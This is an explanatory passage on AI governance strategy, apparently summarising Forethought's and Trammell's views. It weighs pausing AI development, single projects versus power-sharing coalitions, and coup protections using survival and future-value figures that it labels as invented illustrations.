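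How governments slow AI down could matter as much as whether they do. A country with a large lead could pause without being overtaken, and a single international project would have no rival to race against. But both arrangements could give very few people enormous power. Forethought therefore prefers a project that includes the whole world, a coalition of democracies that share power, or a leading country where power is spread among several companies and there are strong protections against a coup.

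Suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, and governments are considering two ways to slow down:

| Plan | S | F | Existential impact (basis points) | Trajectory impact (basis points) | Total (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project with few limits on its leaders | 0.85 | 0.09 | +50 | −85 | −35 |
| A coalition that shares power | 0.83 | 0.11 | +30 | +83 | +113 |

The single project raises the chance of survival more but lowers the expected value of the future. With S at 0.85, it breaks even only if F stays above 0.094. These figures are invented, but they show why judging a pause takes more than an estimate of how much it would reduce risk.

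Efforts to limit concentrations of power can involve the opposite trade-off. Forethought suggests that democracies could speed up their own AI development to stop autocracies from dominating the world. If that raised F from 0.10 to 0.105 but intensified the race enough to push S below about 0.76, it would do more harm than good. Other measures, such as buying military AI from several suppliers and training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, seem less likely to intensify the race. Preventing a coup could raise either S or F, depending on how bad the regime would have been.

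Making a society more competent might do the most to improve both factors. In the two-worlds example, raising the chance that the world is well run from 50% to 51% adds 18 basis points, about 4 through survival and 14 through value. That is nearly half of the 38 basis points that eliminating existential catastrophe would add. Forethought suggests using AI to improve human decision-making and giving more power to responsible people, though it is hard to know in advance who those people are.

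Trammell sees a similar advantage in persuading people to care about a wider range of beings. If this works, it could make wars less likely and improve how people treat animals and one another. It would lower the risk of extinction only by making people more compassionate, so the worlds it saved would tend to be good ones.
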